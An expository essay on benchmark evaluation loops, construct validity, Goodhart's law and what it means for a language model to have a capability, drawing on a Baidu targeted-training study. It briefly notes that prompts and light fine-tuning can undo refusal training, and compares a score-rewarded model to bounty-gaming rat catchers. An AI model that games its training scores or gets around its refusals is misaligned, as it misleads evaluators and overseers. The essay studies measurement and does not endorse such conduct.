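# Whether evaluation results that feed back into training still measure model capabilities

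## How test results return to the models they measure

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers test these models throughout development. They use the results to decide what to train on, which version to keep and how to set it up for use, then test the changed system again. This cycle is an evaluation loop. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, describes evaluation in present-day AI as a main way of improving systems as well as assessing them.

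Researchers, customers and governments also use the same results to measure capability, meaning what a model can reliably do under suitable conditions rather than what it did on one test. The question is whether the results still measure capability when the developer built the model with the test in mind. Nguyen gives the usual reason for doubt, which is Goodhart's law, the claim that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control.

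### Weights, training and scores

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the millions to trillions of numbers that determine how it turns a stretch of text into probabilities for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). In pretraining, the developer runs the model over an enormous collection of text, much of it from the internet. At each position, the training program computes a loss, which is larger the less probability the model gave to the token that actually follows. It then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss. The result is a "base model" with general background knowledge. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), this stage often takes more computation than any other.

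Later training adjusts the same weights using different material. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies requests paired with good responses, and the model learns to produce similar responses. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts, a scoring rule or a stand-in for human raters grades them, and the training program makes the well-graded attempts more probable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the stages of training often overlap and repeat. A developer who dislikes a test result can go back and continue pretraining on other text. The weights do not change between training runs, and testing a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the weights, does not change it.

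A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, treat it as a task and a metric that together stand for some phenomenon. In GSM8K, a widely used benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the final answer matches the stored one. A score is the number a model obtains under stated conditions, and a good deal hangs on the conditions. Li, Yuan and Xu (2026), in *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*, treat a score as the joint product of five things, plus noise:

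$$\text{score} = \text{Test}(\text{items}, \text{prompt}, \text{decoding}, \text{marking rule}, \text{model}) + \text{noise}$$

Decoding is the method of picking each token from the model's probabilities, and the marking rule covers both finding the answer in the model's text and grading it. Li and colleagues offer the formula as a reminder of how much besides the model affects the score, not for use in calculations.

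Results get back into development by three routes:

- **Training data.** The developer finds out what the model gets wrong and adds text or exercises that might teach it. The next training run then changes the weights.
- **Choice among models.** The developer trains several candidates, or saves many checkpoints of one, scores them all and keeps the best. No weights move in response to the test, but the scores settle which weights reach the public.
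- **Prompts and scaffolds.** The developer leaves the weights alone and tries other instructions, or another scaffold (the software that supplies a model with prompts, tools, memory and repeated attempts), until the score goes up. Any gain belongs to the model and its surroundings together.

### One loop, step by step

Most developers keep the first route to themselves. Li and colleagues, who work at the Chinese internet company Baidu, published theirs in unusual detail.

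The starting checkpoint did acceptably on general tests but badly on hard mathematics. It solved 0.05% of the 2025 problems from the AIME, an American competition for strong secondary-school students, with one try at each. It solved none of the 2026 problems, even with 128 tries at each.

The researchers next looked at which kinds of mathematics the model got wrong. They took 9,304 items from three other benchmarks (GSM8K, MathQA and MATH) and labelled each with the operations needed to solve it, such as arithmetic, setting up an equation or keeping track of several constraints. Two language models did the labelling, and people settled the cases where the two disagreed. The researchers then grouped the model's answers by label. The model was right 74% of the time on items that needed only arithmetic, but 27% of the time on items that combined arithmetic with four other operations (matching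 concepts, setting up equations, chaining steps and manipulating symbols). It was right about 24% of the time on items that involved tracking constraints. The model's weakness was therefore mainly in combining operations, so training it on more arithmetic would have been the wrong remedy.

To turn this into a choice of data, they gave each operation, pair or triple F a weakness score:

$$\text{Weak}(F) = \omega(F)\,\big(A_{\text{raw}}(F) + A_{\text{pair}}(F) + A_{\text{comp}}(F)\big)$$

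The first term in the bracket is the amount by which the group's error rate exceeds the overall error rate. The second, which applies to pairs, is the accuracy lost when one operation is combined with another. The third, which applies to triples, is the loss beyond that expected from the pairs. The factor ω shrinks the score of groups with few items, where a high error rate may be due to chance.

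The researchers had a 15-billion-token pool of synthetic mathematics exercises, filtered to remove overlap with the tests and labelled with the same vocabulary. They drew 10 billion tokens from it, favouring exercises that required the weakest combinations, and included them in a training run of 100 billion tokens. A control run used the same starting checkpoint, recipe and quantity of exercises from the pool, but its exercises were drawn without regard to the diagnosis.

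Then they tested all three checkpoints. The figures are percentages of problems solved. With 128 tries, a problem counts as solved if at least one succeeds.

| Test | Starting checkpoint | Control | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 69.67 | 69.90 | 68.61 |
| MathQA | 52.16 | 52.53 | 53.27 |
| MATH | 41.92 | 42.48 | 42.82 |
| AIME 2025, one try | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| AIME 2025, 128 tries | 6.67 | 6.67 | 26.67 |
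| AIME 2026, one try | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.47 |
| AIME 2026, 128 tries | 0.00 | 6.67 | 26.67 |

Scores on the three benchmarks used for the diagnosis barely changed, and the GSM8K score fell. The large gains were on the AIME, which was not used to choose the exercises, and appeared only when the model had many attempts. Li and colleagues interpret this to mean that the targeted training made the model somewhat more likely to produce lines of reasoning it had almost never produced before, without making them its usual answer. The control had the same amount of practice and gained much less, so the targeting is the most likely cause.

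The significance of the AIME gain is harder to judge. A year's AIME has thirty problems, so if the evaluation used all of them, 6.67% is two problems and 26.67% is eight. Each figure also comes from a single checkpoint. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 128 random guesses would include the correct answer to a given problem about one time in eight. The targeted model did clearly better than that, but the starting checkpoint did worse, which suggests that many of its attempts never produced a usable answer. Part of the improvement could be that more of them now do.

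### What a score can be evidence for

That suspicion concerns construct validity, or how well a test score supports claims about the attribute the test is said to measure. The idea comes from psychological testing, where examiners had to defend tests of attributes, such as personality, that nobody can observe directly. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies this theory to machine learning and identifies two risks. A test can leave out part of the attribute (construct underrepresentation), or something irrelevant to the attribute can affect the score (construct irrelevance).

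Li and colleagues found a case of construct irrelevance in another model. After further pretraining, its score on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, fell from 47.27 to 25.14 while its scores on fifteen other benchmarks rose. This looked like a loss of reasoning ability, and a developer who trusted the score would have looked for reasoning exercises to train the model on. But when the researchers read the responses to 5,545 of the questions, they found that the extracted answer began with the correct one in 69% of cases, up from 50% before the further pretraining. The model then kept writing, and the marking rule rejected any answer followed by extra text. A setting in the training code had stopped the model from learning to produce the marker that ends a document. A new run with the same data and the corrected setting scored 66.44, and the share of answers that began correctly stayed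 at 69%.

The AIME can illustrate underrepresentation. Candidates sit it without a calculator, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. Bean and colleagues point out that success on such problems would not predict success with larger numbers. Of the 445 language-model benchmarks they reviewed, only 53.4% came with some evidence of construct validity, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

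Researchers disagree to some extent about what would count as good evidence. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) calls for a theory of how capabilities relate to one another and to their tests, so that a claim about "reasoning" has implications that other results can contradict. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses statistical methods to estimate a set of underlying capabilities from many benchmark results, then checks how well they predict results on benchmarks of a different kind. Both distinguish the score from the capability, as any answer to whether results that feed back into training still measure capabilities must. What it takes for a model to have a capability needs a separate analysis.

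Validity is also a property of the claims people draw from a score, and they draw at least four kinds. They may claim a level of ability (this model can solve about 70% of problems of this sort), a rank (it is better at them than its rival), or progress (this year's models are better than last year's). They may also make a claim about performance outside the test, for instance that the model will help a pupil with homework that isn't in any benchmark.

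Feeding test results back into training can make scores misleading for one purpose while leaving them reliable for another. Suppose three developers each train their model on the answer format of a word-problem test, and each score rises by eight points although the models are no better at mathematics. The ranking of the three models is as accurate as before, but each score now looks eight points too high, and a comparison with last year's models, which didn't have this training, would wrongly suggest eight points of progress in mathematics. If only one developer had trained its model this way, the ranking could be wrong as well.

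### A thermometer wired to a heater

When a score helps to make a new model, it still measures the earlier model that was tested, so it is not partly measuring itself. Li and colleagues' starting checkpoint scored 69.67 on GSM8K, and their later work did not change that checkpoint or its capabilities. Their diagnosis affected the next model, which has different weights and got its own score when they tested it.

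The influence of test results on the second model's training does not disqualify its score either. If a thermometer turns on a heater whenever it reads below 20 degrees, its readings help determine the room's temperature, but they still measure it, and a second thermometer on the far wall will agree with them. If the heater is instead placed directly under the first thermometer's bulb, where it warms hardly anything else, the same wiring will bring the reading up to 20 while the room stays cold.

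Test-specific skill is whatever raises a model's score on a test without raising the capability the test is meant to measure. A score can still measure a capability that it helped to cause. But it becomes misleading if the training it prompted mostly improved test-specific skill, and the score alone cannot reveal whether that happened. The AIME gave Li and colleagues a mostly independent check. They chose their exercises without using it, but its low scores were part of the reason they had looked for a weakness in mathematics.

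## What it means for a model to have a capability

Li and colleagues' targeted model solved more AIME problems than the control. Whether that made it more capable depends partly on what a capability is. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt an answer from philosophical work on human abilities. On their account, a model can do something exactly when it would reliably succeed at it if it "tried". "Tried" needs the most explaining, because they don't want the answer to depend on whether language models have intentions or are agents.

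### What a single correct answer leaves open

Harding and Sharadin begin with a naive test of whether a model can do some task. The evaluator picks a way of generating questions and a rule for what counts as success. For adding two-digit numbers, each question is a pair of numbers and success means giving their sum. Next the evaluator fixes the background conditions, such as the wording of the prompt, and puts one question to the model. The evaluator concludes that the model has the capability if it answers correctly and lacks it otherwise.

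An evaluation may ask the wrong questions, which is a failure of construct validity. In Harding and Sharadin's running example, an examiner wants to know whether Kevin can tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. If the examiner shows him only Yuan dynasty vases, the results are evidence of this ability only to the extent that Yuan and Ming vases are alike. Even with the right vases, the naive method can go wrong in three ways.

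A correct answer might be a guess. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program, UNIFORM, that ignores its input and picks every token at random. UNIFORM has some tiny chance of giving any answer a language model gives, yet it has almost no capabilities in the relevant sense. They therefore require reliability, meaning success across a range of questions. The reliability needed depends on the task, and for something like hate speech a single instance may be a concern. The AIME gains look modest by this standard, since Li and colleagues' targeted model still failed almost every time when given a single try.

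Kevin might also have the skill and fail anyway, because the room is dark or he is distracted. Cognitive scientists, following the linguist Noam Chomsky, separate competence (the underlying capacity) from performance (what someone does on a particular occasion). A person can perform well without the competence, or badly despite having it. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) contrasts a student who passes by cheating with one who knows the material and fails through anxiety.

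When a language model has a capability but doesn't show it, the reason is often the format of the test. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a false-belief test, which checks whether someone can tell that another person believes something untrue. A base model may be unable to reply in the form the test requires, yet show the competence in the probabilities it assigns to different completions of the text. Prompts and sampling methods can also change a model's performance considerably. Harding and Sharadin want an account of capabilities that allows a capability to stay the same when the method of eliciting it changes.

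The remaining problem is coincidence. Kevin could get vase after vase right and still be unable to detect forgeries. He may have seen these vases before, with their labels, and memorised which are forgeries, in which case the test shows only that he can recognise vases he has already seen. Or he may sort them by condition, and the battered ones happen to be the forgeries.

Harding and Sharadin give the example of a model prompted with "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" The answer 57 is correct, but it is no evidence that the model can add. They also cite real cases, including a 2019 study by McCoy and colleagues of BERT, an early language model that scored highly on tests of whether one statement follows from another. Much of its success came from crude rules, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. Its performance fell when the researchers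 wrote examples on which those rules give the wrong answer.

### Succeeding when it "tries"

Harding and Sharadin suggest that people who build and test models mostly use what philosophers call the orthodox analysis of ability. On this view, a model can do a task if and only if there is some set of background conditions in which it reliably succeeds across suitable questions. This rules out lucky guesses, because they aren't reliable. It also means that failure in one set of conditions, such as a dark room, doesn't show a lack of ability, because success may be possible in another. But the analysis doesn't rule out coincidental success, since a model that has memorised a test reliably succeeds on it.

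Their own conditional analysis still involves searching for favourable conditions, but it changes what the evaluator has to find there. On this analysis, a model can do a task if and only if there is some set of background conditions under which, reliably across suitable questions, its output succeeds if the model is trying to do the task. A model is "trying" when the best explanation of its output is that it is directed at the task.

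An explanation of this sort should predict what would happen if things were different, and Harding and Sharadin base a behavioural test on this. The evaluator makes small changes to the input, called perturbations. Perturbations relevant to the task change the question, while irrelevant ones change only how the prompt expresses it. The output counts as directed at the task if and only if it changes under the relevant perturbations and stays the same under the irrelevant ones.

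If a model answers "What is 23 + 34?" with 57 by adding, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24 and stay at 57 when the prompt becomes "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" If the prompt instead tells the model to output 57 whatever the question, the answer fails the first condition because it stays at 57 when 23 becomes 24. A prompt that asks for a random number between 50 and 60 may also produce 57, but that answer fails the second condition because replacing "+" with "plus" will probably produce another number.

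Harding and Sharadin point out that an evaluator has to find cases where rival explanations of a model's behavior predict different outputs. For example, a model that multiplies whenever a user asks for a sum answers 782 to 23 + 34. Its answer changes to 816 when 23 becomes 24 and stays the same when only the wording changes, so it looks like a model that is trying to add. A better perturbation is 24 + 33, because a model that adds correctly should still answer 57, while the model that multiplies answers 792.

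An output can pass this test and still be wrong, in which case the model tried and failed. In the full evaluation, the evaluator first asks the model many questions under several sets of conditions and discards every output that fails a perturbation test chosen in advance. The model has the capability if it reliably answers the remaining questions correctly under at least one set of conditions.

Some elementary probability, which is not in Harding and Sharadin's paper, helps to show how this differs from an ordinary score. Under any one set of conditions,

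$$P(\text{correct}) = P(\text{try})\,P(\text{correct}\mid\text{try}) + P(\text{no try})\,P(\text{correct}\mid\text{no try})$$

An ordinary score estimates the left-hand side of the equation. The capability depends on P(correct | try) under the conditions that make it highest. So a score can rise for several reasons, and the common techniques Harding and Sharadin discuss affect different terms of the equation. Putting solved examples in the prompt helps get the model to try the task. Having it write out intermediate steps makes an attempt more likely to succeed. Training a model to refuse harmful requests mostly reduces how often it tries. Special prompts and a little further training can undo the refusals, which Harding and Sharadin take as a sign that the capability is still there. Memorised answers belong to the last term.

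When people care about what a model will actually do, Harding and Sharadin recommend reporting how often it tries as a separate figure. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) makes a similar distinction in statistical form. More of a capability always improves performance, whereas too much or too little of a propensity, or tendency to behave in a certain way, can do harm.

### Where the model ends

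To claim that a model can do something, we also have to decide what counts as part of the model. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its core function, the calculation that produces its next-token probabilities. This function depends only on the model's weights and architecture (how the calculation is arranged). They treat everything else as background conditions, including the prompt, the scaffold, the rule for picking tokens and even the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens.

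They defend the choice by noting that, in practice, researchers vary these things while testing what they regard as one model. The choice also fits a suggestion in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) that a model's competence lies in the probabilities it assigns to text, and its performance in what it writes in response to prompts.

Harding and Sharadin regard the boundary between a model and its surroundings as largely a matter of convention. They propose a rule for drawing it, which they call the "fixed point" perspective. If evaluators hold some feature of the surroundings constant in all evaluations of a model, it makes sense to count that feature as part of the model. For example, if nobody ever tests a certain set of weights without the same search tool attached, the search tool is part of the model. In mathematics, by contrast,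 a fixed point is a state that a process maps to itself, as halving maps 0 to 0. An evaluation loop has a fixed point in this sense if another round of testing and training would leave the model unchanged, which could happen even if the evaluators varied every prompt and tool.

What counts as the same model affects how to describe the ways test results feed back into development. Any change to the weights produces a new model. Harding and Sharadin apply this even to light fine-tuning, since they see only a difference of degree between fine-tuning a model and training a new one from its weights. When a developer scores several candidates and keeps the best, each candidate's capabilities don't change. When a developer finds a better prompt for the same weights, the higher score shows more of what the model could already do.

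That last verdict depends on what evaluators hold constant by convention, though. If every evaluation used the old prompt, that prompt was part of the model, and changing it produces a new model. Evaluators can therefore describe the same eight-point gain as a discovery about the old model or as the result of creating a better one.

### Three models with the same high score

Philosophers distinguish generic abilities from specific ones. "Jian can hit a home run" is a generic claim, and "Jian can hit a home run on the next pitch" is a specific one. Harding and Sharadin define generic capabilities, but they also extend the idea of a specific capability to the setting in which people will use a model. To assess a specific capability, the evaluator uses the questions the model will receive in that setting and varies only the conditions that can vary there. If a model can write malicious code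 but the product it runs in has a filter that blocks all such code, the model has the generic capability but lacks the specific one. Philosophers call the generic ability "masked" in such cases. A standard example is a person who can break a vase, but not while it is wrapped in thick padding.

Suppose three models get the same high score on a test of mathematical word problems.

The first model has memorised the test. When an evaluator changes the numbers in a problem, the model gives the stored answer to the original, so its outputs are not directed at solving the problems and the evaluator has to discard them. The high score shows a specific capability, for a setting where only these problems come up, but it is no evidence of a generic one. Harding and Sharadin note that an auctioneer could usefully employ Kevin if every vase brought in was one he had already seen. The discarded answers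 are not evidence about whether the model can solve word problems, and it may do well on ones it hasn't seen. If it does badly on those under every set of conditions the evaluator tries, that is evidence that it lacks the generic capability.

Some researchers define capability in a way that removes this distinction. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) defines it as what a system can do under a stated evaluation protocol. This is close to operationalism, the view that the procedure for measuring a quantity defines that quantity. Under this definition, the first model has whatever capability the protocol tests.

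The second model has trained on ten thousand problems similar to those in the test, but not on the test itself. The conditional analysis does not consider how a model acquired its skill. If the model's answers to new problems depend on the numbers and not the wording, and are reliably correct, it has the generic capability to solve problems of that kind, as does a student who learned by practising. It may still lack a broader capability. Success on one type of word problem does not establish mathematical reasoning in general, and the evaluator would need a wider range of questions to test for that. It is also possible that the ten thousand problems and the test share an accidental pattern, and that the model relies on it, as BERT did.

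If a model has a capability after practice, that also doesn't prove it had the capability before, because the earlier model had different weights. But according to Harding and Sharadin, if very little training is enough to produce success, the earlier model probably had the capability already. Whether ten thousand practice problems count as very little training depends on how much computation the training took compared with the original training.

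The third model succeeds only inside a scaffold that the developer built for this test. Suppose the scaffold splits each problem into steps, gives them to the model one at a time and formats the final answer as required. If the outputs pass the perturbation test, the model tries and reliably succeeds under some set of conditions, so it has the generic capability. It lacks the specific capability in any product without the scaffold. If the scaffold itself does the mathematics and the model only passes the problem along, the success belongs to the model and scaffold together. Harding and Sharadin suggest treating the whole as a new model when scaffolding becomes especially complex.

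So the first and third models can have the same score for nearly opposite reasons. The first can pass this test and perhaps nothing else. The third can do the kind of task the test is about, but may be of little use without the scaffold.

### Whether behaviour can show what a model is trying to do

Different explanations can predict the same behaviour, in which case no change to the test can distinguish them. There are 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, so a model could in principle store every sum in a table. It would pass the test for addition under every change that stays within two digits. Harding and Sharadin would apparently accept that this model can add two-digit numbers, since they say that if Kevin had memorised all Ming vases, it would be fair to say that he can detect forgeries. Testing the model on three-digit numbers would show that it lacks the wider capability.

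They are more cautious about capabilities such as understanding language, which philosophers distinguish from sensitivity to which words tend to occur together. If the two produce identical behaviour in all conditions, their perturbation test cannot tell them apart. They reply that the test is only one way of applying the definition, and that the evaluator may have to look inside the model and alter its internal states to see how the output changes.

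*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes work of this kind on grammar. A model that follows the grammar should give "are" a higher probability than "is" after "The keys to the cabinet", even though the nearest noun is singular. A model that does this could still be relying on some shallow cue. But when researchers erased the information about singular and plural from a model's internal states, it got worse at making verbs agree with their subjects, which is strong evidence that it had been using that information. Millière and Buckner recommend combining such interventions with carefully designed behavioural experiments.

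Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, are less confident in examining a model's internals. They consider methods that match internal states to everyday psychological categories, such as belief and intention, too fragile to settle the important questions unless behaviour grounds them. If they are right, Harding and Sharadin's reply works better for subject-verb agreement, where researchers know which information to look for, than for finding a general internal sign that a model is trying.

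It is also hard in practice to decide which changes are irrelevant. In translation, almost any change to the input changes the correct output, so there may be no irrelevant changes to make. And if a model might have memorised a question, nobody knows how much rewording it takes to be sure that the question is new. Harding and Sharadin accept both points as limits of their test. They also restrict the changes to those that produce inputs the model could receive in use so, for example, an evaluator shouldn't translate a question into Finnish if all the users write in English.

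Another problem with the test is that it discards answers that change with the wording, which can inflate a model's score. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 60 of them it is right under every wording. On the other 40 its answer varies with the wording and is right half the time. An ordinary test would give it about 80%. The perturbation test removes the 40 unstable questions and gives it a perfect score on the remaining 60. Harding and Sharadin offer a partial remedy. They say that the evidence is stronger the more questions a model tries, and that evaluators should be wary when it tries only a narrow range.

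Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, suggest a way of keeping the unstable answers. They argue that any score already presupposes some theory of capability, and that most evaluations leave theirs unstated. In the simplest of the models they consider, the result on question *i* is

$$\phi_i = \theta_i + s(x_i) + \epsilon_i$$

where θ is the capability on that question, s(x) is the systematic effect of the wording x, and ε is random noise. If the effects of wording average out to zero over all the ways in which people would naturally put the question, the evaluator can estimate the capability by averaging over wordings, and the model in the example gets its 80%. The trouble is that a typical benchmark has one hand-written wording for each question, and nobody has observed the full range of natural ones. Jo and Wilson's method therefore also depends on a judgement about which rewordings to include.

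### Whether "some conditions" is too generous

The conditional analysis requires only one favourable set of conditions, and almost any model could succeed with a sufficiently helpful prompt, such as one that contains the answer. Harding and Sharadin reply that a model that repeats the answer from its prompt is not trying to do the task, so the evaluator should exclude such conditions. They admit that this takes work, especially when the developer keeps the training data secret and the evaluator has to check for memorised answers without seeing it.

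A prompt that contains a complete method is harder to rule out. If the prompt tells a model to add the units, carry where necessary and then add the tens, its answers will change with the numbers but not with the wording. By this test, the model can add. A model that follows instructions well would then have nearly every capability for which someone can write out the steps. Whether that is too generous depends on the purpose. A government worried about misuse may well want to know what the model could do for somebody who has the steps, but a company that plans to sell it to people who don't have them should look at what it can do without them.

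The word "some" also makes capabilities easier to establish than to rule out. An evaluator can show that favourable conditions exist by finding them, but a failed search may only mean that the evaluator missed the right prompt. Harding and Sharadin conclude that a fair comparison between two models should use the best conditions for each, even if the prompts differ. A shared prompt may favour one of the models.

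The opposite problem arises with models that never try. Suppose training worked so well that no prompt could get a model to attempt hate speech. Most people would say the model had lost the ability, yet it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried. Harding and Sharadin doubt that this conditional has a definite truth value, but they offer an amendment from Mandelkern and colleagues' work on human ability. The model must have some action practically available to it and would typically succeed at the task if it tried that action. For a model that only writes text, they measure an action's availability by the total probability of the outputs that would count as performing it. Availability is then a matter of degree, and training that makes such outputs extremely rare comes close to removing the ability.

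The rest of the account mostly treats a capability as something a model either has or lacks, but people who use scores usually want to know how capable the model is. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, partly fills this gap. He treats capabilities as hidden factors that cause differences in test performance, a view he considers broadly equivalent to the conditional analysis, and he relates those factors to task difficulty. For a system that solves mazes, he would report the largest maze size it can reliably solve. That figure shouldn't change if the examiner replaces easy mazes with hard ones, although the percentage of mazes solved will.

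More recent work also builds on the account. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) defines a system as having a capability if it "would reliably succeed if it tried". In *Just aware enough*, Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026) adopt all three demands for their method of evaluating awareness in artificial systems. They define awareness as the ability to use information in pursuit of a goal. They recommend a battery of tasks, with separate measures of how consistent a system is across trials, how well it copes with disturbances and how far it adapts to new conditions.

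Meertens and colleagues would also leave the unit of evaluation open at the start, because testing the drones in a swarm one at a time reveals little about what the swarm can do. This bears on Harding and Sharadin's choice to treat the core function as the model, since testing one copy of a language model could likewise reveal little about what a scaffold can do when it runs many copies and has them check each other's work.

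## When pressure on a score raises the capability and when it raises only the score

A developer who wants a higher score can make the model better at the kind of work the test samples, or just better at the test. People who expect the second usually cite Goodhart's law. Three versions of the law are in circulation, each by a different author, and they make different claims.

### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

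Charles Goodhart, a British economist who advised the Bank of England, stated the law in a 1975 paper on monetary policy. He wrote that an observed regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes", and repeated those words in an article on the European Central Bank (Goodhart, 2006). By a regularity he meant a statistical relation. For example, a central bank might notice that prices rise after the money supply grows quickly, and try to hold down inflation by restricting the money supply. If people then turn to kinds of credit that the bank does not count, the old relation breaks down, even though nobody has falsified anything. Goodhart has since called the law "a throwaway line in a speech", according to Radix's *Big data*.

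Models with higher benchmark scores have tended to be more capable. Goodhart's claim is a reason to doubt that this regularity will hold among models whose developers tried to raise the score.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell held that the more people use a social indicator, such as a crime rate or exam results, to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes" it is there to monitor. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) quote his version of Goodhart's law in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* and note that it arguably came first.

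One of Campbell's examples was a scheme in Texarkana, where outside contractors taught children who were behind at school and earned more when the children's test scores rose. The contractors taught them the answers to particular test questions. They defended this on operationalist grounds, arguing that the agreed goal was a better score on that test. Campbell thought that achievement tests could be valuable indicators as long as teachers aimed at general competence, but lost this value when the scores became the goal.

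Campbell, unlike Goodhart, also claimed that pressure on a measure can damage the process being measured. In slides on education policy, the economist Derek Neal gives a simple mechanism for this: teaching time is roughly fixed, so coaching for the test replaces teaching. The same could happen to developers, whose computation and staff time are limited. A model drilled in the format of a mathematics test may end up worse at mathematics than if its developer had ignored the test.

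The most popular wording of Goodhart's claim is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote it in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) presents it as a more accessible form of the claim. Many researchers now call it Goodhart's law, including Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies on the evaluation and safety of language models.

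Strathern's sentence is stronger than the other two, though. Goodhart wrote that regularities tend to collapse, and Campbell treated the damage as a matter of degree. Taken literally, Strathern's sentence would mean that any test becomes worthless once a developer aims at it.

Her next sentence makes the more modest claim that the more universities expect students to get an upper second, a good class of British degree, the less it distinguishes between them. That would be true even if the students had all learned more. Benchmarks have the same problem, which researchers call saturation. Ulurmak and Kurban cite an analysis of sixty widely used benchmarks in which 29 had high or very high saturation, meaning that the leading models' scores were bunched closely together. Such a benchmark is a poor guide to which of the leading models is best, but their high scores may still reflect real capability.

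### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as what happens when optimisation breaks down the statistical relation between a goal and its proxy. Here the goal is capability and the proxy is the score. They distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together.

The *regressional* mechanism requires only an imperfect measure. If a score is capability plus random error, then choosing the highest scorers also favors those with large errors in their favor. Suppose a developer tests twenty equally good checkpoints on thirty problems, and each checkpoint has a 50% chance of solving each problem. The highest-scoring checkpoint will typically solve about 20 and the lowest-scoring about 10. The developer keeps the one that solved 20, even though it is no better than the others.

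Manheim and Garrabrant argue that no inexact measure can avoid this, but *Embedded Agency* (2019) says it seems the easiest of the four to beat, because Bayes' theorem gives the correction. Someone who knows how noisy the scores are can lower the winner's score by the right amount. The highest scorer is also still at least as good a bet as any other.

In the *extremal* mechanism, optimisation pushes the score into a range where its relation to the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds faster than it was designed for. Mistakes in a benchmark's stored answers could have the same effect. Suppose 3% of the answers are wrong. Among models that score between 40 and 80, a higher score is still good evidence of greater capability. But a model that solved every problem correctly would score 97, so a model that scores 100 has reproduced the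 mistakes, most likely because it saw them in training.

Both of these can arise when someone only selects from what already exists, but the *causal* mechanism requires an intervention. Manheim and Garrabrant imagine students whose scores on two tests are correlated. A teacher then trains them all in general test-taking skills. This removes one reason the same students did well on both tests, so the correlation will probably fall. A developer does something similar by training a model to eliminate implausible options in multiple-choice questions. The model's scores rise on every multiple-choice benchmark, whatever the subject, but become less useful for predicting how it will do when there are no options to choose from. In the crudest case, the teacher simply changes the grades, which has no effect on learning.

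This distinction also applies to how test results feed back into development. Using them to choose among finished models is selection, which can at most mislead the developer about the chosen model. Using them to change the training data is an intervention, which can alter how scores relate to capability in the resulting models.

The *adversarial* mechanism involves another party with different aims. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* describes how the French authorities in colonial Hanoi paid a bounty for rat tails, and rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed. Customers who choose models from a public ranking give developers a similar incentive. A developer who rewards a model for high scores during training may also be in the position of the French authorities, with the model in the position of the rat catchers.

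*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects to this classification on the grounds that "adversarial" covers too much to be useful and that the original law doesn't seem to have been about the regressional case. The second objection seems historically correct, since Goodhart was concerned with what happens when someone tries to control a quantity. But developers still need to know about regressional error, whatever it is called.

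Ulurmak and Kurban warn that any of the four mechanisms could have produced a high score followed by poor results elsewhere. To identify the mechanism, a researcher needs direct evidence of selection, extrapolation, intervention or adversarial behaviour. The remedies also differ. For example, correctly lowering the top model's score to account for luck will not help if the model has memorised the answers.

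El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the harm done by pressure on a score depends critically on how common very large gaps between score and capability are. If such gaps are extremely rare, a very high score still probably comes from a capable model, but if the distribution of gaps has a long tail, the highest scores may belong mostly to models with enormous gaps. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law weak when optimising the measure too far is merely useless for the goal, and strong when it harms the goal.

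### Two paths from training to a score

Training can raise a score by two paths:

$$\text{training} \rightarrow \text{capability} \rightarrow \text{score}$$

$$\text{training} \rightarrow \text{test-specific skill} \rightarrow \text{score}$$

Training to raise a score can improve the capability being measured, which keeps the score valid, or it can raise only the score, like heating a thermometer's bulb instead of the room. Most training probably does some of both. For example, ten thousand word problems can teach a model to set up equations and also to put its final answer where the marking program checks for it.

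How much this matters for comparisons depends less on the amount of test-specific skill than on how unevenly it is spread. An illustration with invented numbers shows why. Let each model's score be the sum of its capability *C* and its test-specific skill *T*, both in points. Suppose that the two are independent across models and follow bell curves, with a standard deviation of 10 points for capability and 5 for test-specific skill. For two models whose scores differ by ΔS, the expected difference in capability is

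$$E[\Delta C \mid \Delta S] = \frac{\sigma_C^2}{\sigma_C^2 + \sigma_T^2}\,\Delta S$$

The fraction is the share of the variation in scores that comes from capability. Here it is 100/125, so a 10-point lead in score predicts an 8-point lead in capability. The higher-scoring model has about a 90% chance of being more capable.

Now suppose that some developers prepare hard for the test and others don't, which raises the standard deviation of test-specific skill to 20. The fraction falls to 100/500. The same 10-point lead now predicts a capability lead of only 2 points, and the probability that the leader is more capable falls to about 56%.

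If every developer prepares equally, the scores are all too high, but the ranking and the gaps between models don't change, as with the three developers who all trained their models on the same answer format.

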